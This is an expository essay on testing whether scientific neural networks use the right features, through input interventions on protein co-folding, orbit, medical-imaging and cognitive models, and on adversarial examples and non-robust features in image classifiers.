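One can describe the network as combining kinetic and potential energy, total and kinetic energy, or total energy and the Lagrangian. The activations, the outputs and the effect of every intervention are the same under all three descriptions, and a linear probe will recover each of these quantities perfectly. This ambiguity would not arise if a single unit depended on kinetic energy alone, and Jensen accepts that such local representations are unproblematic.

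Philosophers disagree about whether an ordinary network represents physical quantities. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, holds that networks do represent their targets, as highly idealized models. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, replies to such views that generic networks lack the interpretive work by which scientists connect parts of a model to parts of the world. His interest in theoretical constraints on a network's design suggests a practical answer to Jensen. If physicists build a network in which one unit receives only masses and speeds and another receives only positions, the first unit cannot encode the total energy.

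Training many networks helps with some of these problems. Suppose 30 networks with different seeds all rely on shape. The researcher can then be 95% confident that at least 90% of networks from this training procedure do so, which makes an accident of one run unlikely. This answers the part of Yao and Hagar's argument about different networks with the same accuracy. It doesn't show that shape is part of the phenomenon, because all 30 networks learned from the same data. Agreement is stronger evidence if the networks also differ in design and were trained on data from laboratories with different practices. It is also stronger if other features predicted the label well enough for some of the networks to have used them.

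Agreement between networks does less to answer Jensen's argument. A thousand networks could all compute 3K + U, and the three descriptions would fit each of them. Studying more networks can settle which function training tends to produce, but not which of several equivalent descriptions of that function is right.

Whether this matters depends on why the descriptions are equivalent. Total energy is by definition the sum of the other two, so no experiment could distinguish the descriptions, and a physicist can use whichever is most convenient without losing any predictions. Jensen's other example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, an empirical law that relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. Real gases deviate from it at high pressure, where networks that agree on ordinary measurements may disagree. A researcher can find out which quantities the networks depend on by testing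 them on gases that deviate from the law.

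## Testing the features by changing the input

Attribution methods and probes only suggest which features a network uses. Researchers can test this by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as it should.

### How the test works

The researchers first name a feature C on which the phenomenon depends. They change C, leave everything else alone, and compare the change in the network's output with a prediction they wrote down beforehand. They then change a suspected proxy P and check that the output stays the same. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and let x[C→c′] be the same input with C changed to c′. If Δ is the change that the science predicts and τ is the tolerance, the network passes when

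|f(x[C→c′]) − f(x) − Δ| ≤ τ and |f(x[P→p′]) − f(x)| ≤ τ.

This test would have shown that the classifier followed a trace of sample preparation, even without data from laboratory 3. In 1,000 cases from laboratory 1, reversing C changes none of the classifier's answers, while reversing P changes all of them.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. They found that a network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in the others', so a network could lower its loss by identifying the hospital. Researchers could test for this by replacing one hospital's marker with another's and checking whether the predicted probability of pneumonia changes.

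The main pitfall is that an altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. In laboratory 1, C and P conflict in 14% of cases, so reversing one of them produces a combination that is already in the training data. If they had always agreed, every altered case would be a new combination, and a wrong answer might show only that the classifier fails on unfamiliar inputs. Editing can also leave traces that affect the output. If a network changes its diagnosis after someone erases an ink mark beside a mole, it may be responding to the smudge left by the erasure.

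Researchers can reduce this problem by making an equally large edit where it should not matter, such as erasing a patch of ordinary skin. They can also start with small changes, or use altered cases that occur naturally, such as known mutations. Finally, they can look for a second method that responds correctly to the same altered inputs, which would show that a correct response is possible.

An unchanged output can also be misleading. If shape and charge are closely correlated, a network that normally uses both may still give the same answer when a chemist alters only one.

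The importance of testing a network on inputs outside its range depends on the claim. A biologist who wants the structures of natural proteins may not care how a network performs on impossible ones. But if someone claims the network has learned the physics of binding, impossible proteins are a fair test, because the same forces would act on them.

### Altered binding sites

Structure prediction is a good subject for this test because we can often use physics to predict what a change to the input should do. Newer programs called co-folding models, such as AlphaFold3, predict the shape of a protein together with a ligand, a molecule that binds to it. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold3 places about 81% of small molecules correctly in a standard test, compared with 38% for DiffDock, an earlier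 deep learning method. A placement is correct if the predicted atoms are on average within 2 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre).

Masters and colleagues tested four co-folding models on CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help to hold it in place. The researchers selected the 11 amino acids whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of it and altered all of them in three ways:

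- They replaced all 11 with glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove the contacts that hold ATP.
- They replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, a bulky, water-repelling amino acid, to fill the space.
- They replaced each with an amino acid that differs greatly from it in size and polarity.

For the third change, they measured the difference between amino acids i and j by

d_ij = √((Δp_ij/σ_p)² + (Δv_ij/σ_v)²),

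where Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume, and σ_p and σ_v are the standard deviations of these differences.

They expected all three changes to drive ATP out of the site. To check this, they ran physical simulations that repeatedly move the ligand in and out of the site and estimate how likely it is to be bound.

| Change to the binding site | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Where the four models put ATP |
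|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | In the site |
| All 11 to glycine | 0.42 | In the site, in much the same position |
| All 11 to phenylalanine | 0.00 | Entirely in the site in two models, shifted but still near it in the others |
| All 11 to dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | In the site |

The glycine result is limited evidence against the models. In the simulation, ATP often stayed in the enlarged site, where it could still touch the protein's backbone, so a model that leaves it there is not clearly wrong. The results of the other two changes are much stronger evidence against the claim that the models have learned the physics. Some of the predicted structures also had overlapping atoms.

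To find out whether CDK2 was unusual, the researchers made the same kinds of change to 285 protein–ligand complexes from a standard collection and ran AlphaFold3 on them. Among the predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% were correct for the unaltered proteins. After the changes, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position, so AlphaFold3 moved the ligand in a substantial minority of the cases it had got right. The researchers found no property of the protein, the ligand or the training data that predicted the failures, so a user cannot easily tell whether AlphaFold3 will fail on a particular protein.

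They also altered ligands, with more varied results. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase through its alcohol groups. Attaching a methyl group to an alcohol adds bulk and prevents it from donating a hydrogen bond. In the simulations, the probability of binding was 0.91 for ordinary glucose, 0.81 with one methyl group, 0.06 with two and zero with three or more. AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the glucose out of the binding site gradually as methyl groups were added, and Boltz-1 responded most slowly. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but in their simulations glucose usually stayed bound until the second methyl group was added.

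Another test replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the positively charged site should repel. In the simulations, none of the altered molecules stayed bound. AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out once it had three positive charges, while the other two models hardly moved it. The models therefore respond somewhat to physical changes, but often too weakly and sometimes at the wrong point.

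### Objections to the binding test

In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, one reviewer objected that developers designed these models for molecules already known to bind, so their failure to recognise non-binders is unsurprising. This is a fair description of their training, but the models can place a ligand anywhere on a protein's surface, and they kept placing it in the original pocket even when that pocket was full or had the wrong charge.

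Another reviewer argued that nobody should have relied on the predictions for the altered structures, because the models' confidence was below 90. Masters and colleagues replied that fewer than 5% of their 285 unaltered complexes had a ligand confidence above 90, although about 80% of the predictions were correct. A user who discarded everything below 90 would discard most of the good predictions. Confidence also did little to distinguish the cases where the ligand stayed from those where it moved.

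The same reviewer asked for experimental evidence that the altered proteins do not bind their ligands. The researchers had none and relied on their simulations. They had also tried two quicker physical methods, but these were unreliable. One of them gave a better binding energy for the site filled with phenylalanine (−236 kilojoules per mole) than for the original site (−194). A user who checked AlphaFold3's predictions with this method could therefore miss the errors that the slower simulations exposed.

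The models may have failed because the altered proteins were too unlike natural ones. No natural version of CDK2 has 11 phenylalanines in its binding site, and a model could use physical interactions for natural proteins but be unable to handle this one. The simulations show that a physics-based method can respond sensibly to the altered site, which casts doubt on the broad claim that co-folding models have learned the physics of binding. But the test does not establish which features the models use for ordinary proteins.

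Part of the explanation may be that the alterations barely changed some of the models' inputs. Most co-folding models receive related protein sequences and known structures as well as the protein's own sequence. After 11 substitutions, a database search will probably still return the same related sequences, so much of the input stays the same. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because the researchers note in their reply to the reviewers that Chai-1 made similar mistakes without using related sequences.

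Memory of a particular complex cannot explain every case either. The models had seen CDK2 with ATP in training, but none had seen the other example, the enzyme MEK1 with a certain inhibitor. Three of the four models placed this inhibitor correctly and kept it in almost exactly the same position after each change to the binding site. The fourth got even the unaltered complex wrong. The three models may have learned that molecules of this kind go into this kind of pocket, which is useful for prediction but is not the same as calculating the forces.

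### Newer evidence on binding

Results from later work on Boltz-2, the successor to one of the four models, are more mixed. Like other recent co-folding models, Boltz-2 starts from random noise and turns it into a structure step by step, so different runs can produce different structures. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) introduced a way to estimate how often Boltz-2 would produce each structure, including very rare ones.

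In one of Hasyim's experiments, Boltz-2's prediction changed correctly when he changed the input. The protein p38α has two pockets, and a compound called 4-FPP can bind in either. When Hasyim gave Boltz-2 only the protein and 4-FPP, it put the compound in the main pocket 99.97% of the time. When he added a second compound that also binds in the main pocket, Boltz-2 put the second compound there and moved 4-FPP to the other pocket 99.99% of the time. Crystal structures show the same arrangement. But Boltz-2's training data included closely matching structures, so it may have memorized where the compounds go.

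Memory is a less obvious explanation for another result. Hasyim traced a path by which 4-FPP could slide out of the second pocket and compared it with an independent calculation of the energy along the way. Both profiles had a barrier followed by a shallow dip. However, part of the protein around that pocket moves by 1.5 to 2.5 Å between crystal structures, but by only about 0.2 Å in Boltz-2's predictions.

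Boltz-2 also strongly favoured familiar structures in other tests. Chignolin, a tiny artificial protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 gave it only a 0.0025% chance of leaving the folded state. For MEK1 and the inhibitor used in the earlier study, Boltz-2 found the crystal position 92% of the time, but this structure predates its training cutoff, so the complex did not test Boltz-2 on unseen data as it had the four older models. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has learned some physics and memorised some structures, which fits these results better than either explanation alone.

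Testing models on real mutations avoids the objection that the altered proteins are unrealistic. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predicted changes in protein shape with those measured experimentally after a single amino acid mutation. AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy, particularly for the mutations with the strongest effects. The study covers protein shape rather than where a ligand binds, but it shows that models can respond too weakly to mutations in real proteins as well.

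Studies that do not change the inputs also suggest that similarity to familiar examples matters. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to the training data, on every measure of success used. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* examines a different task, identifying which molecules in a larger set bind. Boltz-2 did as well as or better than a computationally intensive physical calculation for one protein, but worse than ordinary docking software for another. It tended to do better when the binders resembled known molecules in a database that supplied much of its training data.

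These correlations cannot show which feature a model used, since familiar complexes may also be easier for other reasons. Together with the interventions, they still give a drug designer good reason to distrust a predicted position for a new kind of molecule in a new kind of pocket. They do not settle whether AlphaFold2 learned an approximate energy function for folding, because AlphaFold2 is a different model and folding is a different task.

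### Orbits and the law of gravitation

For planetary orbits, researchers know the correct law exactly and do not have to rely on a simulation to tell them what the output should be. Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn the quantities in Newton's law.

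They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their positions so far. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions for solar systems it had not seen.

The network had no output for force, so the researchers could not change a mass and read off the new force. Instead, they retrained the network briefly on small new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network already organised orbits by their state, it should learn from a few examples to predict new quantities that depend on the state, and it should treat orbits in similar states alike.

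The idea is easiest to write down when there are finitely many states and the new task has two possible answers. Let φ(x) be the state of input x, and let m_D(x) be the network's answer after retraining on a small data set D. The researchers use two measures, averaged over many data sets and pairs of inputs:

R = Pr(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′)),

D = 1 − Pr(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

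R is high if differences that leave the state unchanged do not affect the answer. D is high if a different state usually leads to a different answer. R and D correspond to the two halves of the intervention test. Both are needed because a network that always gave the same answer would have a perfect R.

For orbits, the researchers used a continuous version of this test with 100 small data sets. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states. They then retrained it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, but its predictions for the other points were poor.

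In a larger experiment, the researchers retrained the network on forces from thousands of simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on the distance to the sun. The researchers then applied the same procedure to a simple comparison method that received the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar examples. This recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The examples were therefore sufficient to recover the law with a method that already had the right quantities.

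In the main simulations, a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, although the force on it does, so the orbit may not contain enough information to determine the force. Two other experiments avoided this problem. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1. This removed the masses and left only distance and direction, which the network could have calculated from the positions it received. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose movements reveal both masses. Symbolic regression still gave the wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

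A stronger objection is that retraining changes the network, so the test measures what the network readily learns next, not which features it used to predict orbits. The network might have used distances and velocities in a form that brief retraining did not pick up. Vafa and colleagues chose retraining because people often adapt large networks to new tasks. The result is good evidence that the network would not help a physicist who wanted to move from orbits to forces, but weaker evidence about how the network predicts orbits.

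Their experiment with the board game Othello shows that a network can score low on this test and still have learned a good deal about the board. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its top choice was legal about 90% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D, where 1 is perfect. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which makes sense because it was trained only to predict moves. Yet after retraining to judge which colour had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that started untrained.

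Vafa and colleagues also gave three general-purpose language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates and 2% of the force values, and asked them to fill in the rest without saying that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these results should not count as evidence against current models.

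*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the orbit network failed. The task may be part of the reason, because ellipses are enough to predict these orbits, so the training didn't require the network to represent a force. Vafa and colleagues note that a 2023 study did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network whose design already included his laws of motion. The original network is still suitable for an astronomer who only wants positions.

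### Proxies in models trained without labels

The networks that Zech and colleagues studied learned their proxy from labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) show in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that models can also learn proxies when they are trained without labels, which is called unsupervised learning. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him.

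Many unsupervised networks turn an image x into a list of numbers Φ(x), which other researchers then use for their own tasks. The similarity of two images is the product of their lists, entry by entry, added up:

y = Σ_k Φ_k(x) Φ_k(x′).

The attribution method BiLRP divides the similarity score y for two images among pairs of regions, one from each image. Kauffmann and colleagues applied it to PubMedCLIP, a network for medical images, and found that the network treated some X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because they had writing on them.

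They then trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's output to detect COVID-19. Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over patients with and without the disease. The X-rays came from two sources, only one of which included COVID-19 patients. The classifier was right about every image from the source without COVID-19 patients, but in the other source it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it.

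That 40% comes from only 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 59%. More importantly, the attribution method and the comparison of sources make writing on the X-rays a likely cause of the errors, but neither changes the writing, and the two sources could differ in other ways.

The researchers made such a change in an experiment with photographs of trucks. Their BiLRP analysis suggested that CLIP, the general network from which PubMedCLIP was adapted, used a logo in the corner of some pictures of garbage trucks. They inserted the logo into every picture and measured how well classifiers based on several networks could distinguish eight kinds of truck. The table also includes a version of CLIP from which they had removed the internal channels that responded most to text.

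| Network | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without text channels | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

The result is convincing because the other networks serve as a control. If the logo had only made the pictures too strange or covered part of the truck, those networks should have done worse too. Removing the text channels also prevented nearly all of CLIP's drop in performance, which supports text as the cause.

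Text in a picture is arguably not a proxy in CLIP's training task, which is to match pictures with captions, because the text is often an excellent clue to the caption. It becomes a proxy only when someone uses CLIP to classify trucks or X-rays. Kauffmann and colleagues accept that text helps with the original task, but they worry that everyone who builds on the network can inherit the weakness. They also argue that the learning method matters more than the data. The differences between networks support this, but CLIP also learned from different pictures than the others, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of method and data.

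The researchers found a similar problem in anomaly detection, where a program learns what ordinary cases look like and flags unusual ones. Physicists use this approach to search for unknown particles, but the researchers tested it on detecting defects in factory products. One simple detector, D2Neighbors, scores an image by how much its pixels differ from those of the most similar normal images. An attribution method showed that fine background detail unrelated to the defects contributed to these scores.

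The researchers then shrank the images with a better method, which smooths away some of this fine detail. The defects were the same, but D2Neighbors went from missing 4% of defective products to missing 26%, and its F1 score, which combines missed defects with false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more advanced detector that uses a deep network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. When the researchers blurred the images before giving them to the detectors, both scored above 0.9 with either shrinking method.

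Some of this loss may resemble the faulty sensor more than the proxy in laboratory 3. The smoother images received lower anomaly scores overall, so more defective products fell below the threshold, and lowering it might have recovered part of the performance. The test still shows the scores depended on something irrelevant, and a factory that didn't know this would have had no reason to adjust the threshold after improving its images.

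Kauffmann and colleagues describe their study as the first to show that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in anomaly detection. It found that every detector it examined sometimes relied on the wrong features, and that different detectors did so in different ways. This makes it less likely that the later result was peculiar to D2Neighbors and PatchCore.

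### Whether networks recognise objects as people do

In psychology and neuroscience, the scientific claim may be about the network itself. Some researchers propose that deep networks recognise objects in much the same way as people, because the two are about equally accurate. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that similar accuracy is weak evidence for this claim. Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, discusses their argument, which draws on her philosophy of statistics. She holds that data support a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false.

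Suppose one kind of network recognises objects by the arrangement of their parts, as people do, while another uses only the parts. If each kind has a 90% chance of matching human accuracy, then finding that a network matches it does not change the odds of which kind it is. Now suppose researchers rearrange the parts, and the first kind gives a new answer in 90% of cases and the second in 5%. A single new answer multiplies the odds in favour of the first kind by 90/5, or 18.

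Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and networks learned to classify objects from labelled examples. Both the parts of an object and their arrangement indicated its category. The researchers then kept the parts but changed the arrangement, for instance by moving a part from above another to below it. People typically decided that the object was no longer in the category, but the networks' classifications stayed the same. People and networks had agreed until then because either feature was enough to classify the training examples.

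The examples were equally consistent with both rules, so the networks had no reason to prefer the arrangement. But people saw the same kind of examples and still used the arrangement, so the experiment shows a real difference in what people and these networks tend to learn. It does not show that a network could never learn to use the arrangement. Mayo adds that adjusting a network until its answers match people's would not establish that it uses the same features as they do.

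In a comment on her article, Bowers gives a more recent example. Centaur, a language-based model of human behaviour, predicted people's responses better than existing psychological models in 159 out of 160 experiments. Bowers and colleagues then changed the experiments. In a test of short-term memory, where people can repeat about seven digits, Centaur often recalled 256 correctly. It could also produce a reaction time of one millisecond, far shorter than any person's.

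According to Bowers, an editor at *Nature* rejected this criticism partly because nobody should expect Centaur to reproduce human behaviour in "extreme situations". This out-of-range objection has some force for a list of 256 digits, which psychologists would hardly give to anyone. But a limit of about seven digits is one of the best-known facts about human memory, and Bowers reasonably replies that a model of human memory should have some limit. Another journal objected that a model with different training might behave differently. Bowers agrees, but says the published model does not. Centaur can still be useful for predicting ordinary experiments, but its predictive success is not good evidence that it remembers as people do.

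### What the cases share and how researchers chose them

All these models did well on ordinary data, so the researchers had to change the input to find the problem. They also needed to know how the output should respond, which they learned from physical simulations, Newton's law, people's judgements, and the fact that a truck with a logo is still a truck. Scientists searching for something new may not know how the output should respond to a feature they have just found. They can still test for suspected proxies, because they don't need a theory of the phenomenon to know that a hospital's marker or the method of shrinking an image should make no difference.

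The cases do not show how often scientific networks rely on the wrong features, because the researchers were looking for failures and chose models and changes that seemed likely to produce them. If 100 teams each tested a network and only the ten that found a failure published, readers would see ten failures out of ten. Publication can also favour the opposite result. Bowers says journals in his field prefer studies that find similarities between networks and people, and Mayo quotes his group's complaint that reviewers ask for "solutions" as well as failures.

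The test on 285 complexes comes closest to measuring how common the problem is, because the researchers used a standard collection instead of choosing proteins on which AlphaFold3 failed. But it covers only one model and drastic changes, and the complexes were in AlphaFold3's training data. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would have to sample the networks that scientists use, decide on the changes before testing any network, and publish every result.

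## Predictive features that break under tiny changes

A perturbation that people can't see can completely change a network's output. In the best-known example, which Buckner reproduces, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, but a network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

A simple way to produce such a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method. It replaces the input x with

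x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)),

where L is the loss, f(x) is the network's output and y is the correct label. Every number in the input moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The direction is crucial. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, tested a network that sorts small photographs. It was 89% accurate on the originals, 89% after random changes, and 18% after adversarial changes of the same size.

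### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace much of this vulnerability to features that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if, for some ρ > 0,

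E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is *robust* if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ(x), so that for some γ > 0,

E[inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A *useful, non-robust feature* is positively correlated with the correct label on unmodified inputs, but an attacker can make that correlation negative with small changes to the inputs, so that the feature points to the wrong label on average.

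Two equally accurate features can respond very differently to tiny changes. Suppose a single measurement averages +3 in positive cases and −3 in negative ones, with noise of standard deviation 1. Its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 other measurements, with independent noise of the same size, that each average +0.03 in positive cases and −0.03 in negative ones. Each alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their sum averages +300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is also right 99.9% of the time. In the formula above, both features have a usefulness of 0.95. If an attacker can shift every measurement by 0.06, the single measurement's usefulness falls only to 0.93, but the sum shifts by 600 and its usefulness falls to −0.95.

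Unlike feature robustness, these definitions do not depend on whether a feature belongs to the phenomenon being studied. A hospital's metal marker on an X-ray is a proxy, but it can be a robust feature in the machine-learning sense because it is large enough to survive any tiny perturbation. If the 10,000 measurements were a star's brightness at 10,000 wavelengths, all slightly affected by the star's composition, their sum would be non-robust in that sense but would belong to the phenomenon.

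### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the non-robust features were supposed to match the labels. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fall into ten classes.
2. For each training photograph they picked a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that might, for example, turn every dog into a cat.
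3. They altered the photograph very slightly until the network assigned it to the new class, and gave it that label. To a person, it was still plainly a dog, now labelled "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these photographs alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

If spread evenly, the alterations would change each colour value by only about 0.9% of its range. The researchers did the same with larger photographs from ImageNet, grouped into nine classes.

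| Training labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The fixed rule is the harder test because it pairs every visible feature in the training set with the wrong class. A network that learned what dogs look like would label them as cats and score close to zero. The new network must have given considerable weight to something in the alterations that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

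The result also helps explain why an attack designed for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on the altered photographs. The better a design learned from them, the more often the original attacks fooled an ordinary network of that design, as one would expect if the networks used similar non-robust features.

### Objections to the experiment

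The alterations may also have carried some visible information. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) reports a test in which a simple classifier was trained on the altered photographs using only provably robust features. With random labels, it reached 23.5% on ordinary photographs, so robust features account for part of the 63.3%. With labels assigned by the fixed rule, it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. The fixed-rule result is therefore better evidence that fragile features are predictive, even though its accuracy is lower.

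*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the photographs are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace concludes that the labels pass on what the first network had learned. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), by the original researchers, largely accepts this. A mediocre network might label green pictures as frogs, and a second network could learn the same association from those mistakes. But the association helps on new photographs only if frogs really do tend to appear in green pictures. Wallace's result therefore changes the description of the original experiment more than its conclusion.

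The most important limit on the conclusion is that some perturbations exploit faults in one network rather than patterns in the data. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed perturbations that fool one network but leave ten others unaffected. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% when he used ordinary attacks.

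He also trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule can still classify the squares correctly when every pixel changes by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. The network fitted the wrong labels so closely that changes of 0.01 fooled it. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such faults exist, and say they claimed only that useful non-robust features are also a cause of vulnerability. A scientist whose network is fooled by an attack cannot yet tell whether such a fault or a useful non-robust feature is responsible.

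### Non-robust features in biomedical images

Results from photographs of dogs and frogs may not hold for scientific images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five medical datasets: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound. They shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels and allowed the attack to change each pixel by at most 4/255 (1.6%) of the brightness range.

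Networks trained only on the altered images did much better than chance on all five. They scored 59.2% on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays (chance is 50%). These scores, like the others in the study, weight every class equally. Because the new labels were random, leaked visible features may explain part of the result, as they did for CIFAR-10.

The researchers then trained other networks to resist attacks by including attacked images in their training, which discourages reliance on non-robust features. They compared these with ordinary networks on the original test images, attacked images, and images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise, altered contrast and compression.

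| Images | Training | Original | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | about 0% |
| Tissue slides | With attacks | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | about 0% |
| Retinal scans | With attacks | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

Across the five datasets, training with attacks lowered performance on the original images by 2 to 12 points. It raised performance on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points, except on chest X-rays, where it did not help. The networks trained only on non-robust features dropped almost to chance on corrupted images, again except on chest X-rays, where they still did well.

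Mouton and colleagues conclude that non-robust features help when new images resemble the training images and hurt when they do not. The first claim is well supported. The second is plausible, but training with attacks may make a network less sensitive to small pixel changes in general, whatever features it uses. The researchers did not train the ordinary networks on blurred or noisy images, which might have closed much of the gap, and they did not test images from another hospital. The non-robust features may still be related to disease, because blur removes fine tissue texture that a pathologist may need too.

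### Real patterns or artefacts

A feature that predicts the label on new data is more than memorised noise, but Buckner argues that it may still be an artefact, something that the processing method adds to the data, rather than a real pattern in the phenomenon. Artefacts can be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source is, even though the flare was not in the scene. Similarly, when engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives the wrong height.

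A pattern is not an artefact just because people can't see it. Some birds have an additional type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. A biologist who dismissed these contrasts might never understand how the birds choose mates.

Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet only the first seems a reasonable prediction. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors. But our ancestors had no need to predict protein folds, and networks may have found patterns that predict them better than the ones that seem natural to us.

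Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on its use. The overshoot helps an engineer locate a jump but interferes with measuring it. Buckner proposes three ways to investigate a suspicious feature.

One approach is to classify fragile features by their causes. Image-generating networks used to produce faint checkerboard patterns, until researchers traced these to the way one operation moved across the image and changed it. Buckner begins with two types of non-robust feature from Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). An ensemble combines many weak features into a strong one, like the sum of 10,000 measurements. A containment mixes a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Scientists might want to keep an ensemble but could replace a containment with its useful part. Goh points out that the definition of Ilyas and colleagues cannot separate the two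 types, although their fixed-rule experiment can, because an attack on a containment would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the attacked images would fail on ordinary ones.

Researchers can also use triangulation, which here means checking whether networks with different designs and settings learn the same feature. Buckner adds that researchers need to know which settings produce which artefacts before they can choose what to vary.

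The third is intervention. Buckner once had visual migraines whenever he cycled through a certain forest on a sunny day. The jagged pattern in his vision predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed the forest. If a network predicts protein folds from some obscure pattern in the chain, biologists could try to use the pattern to produce a chosen fold. Success would be strong evidence that the pattern is real. Buckner doesn't require this, because interventions aren't possible in some sciences.

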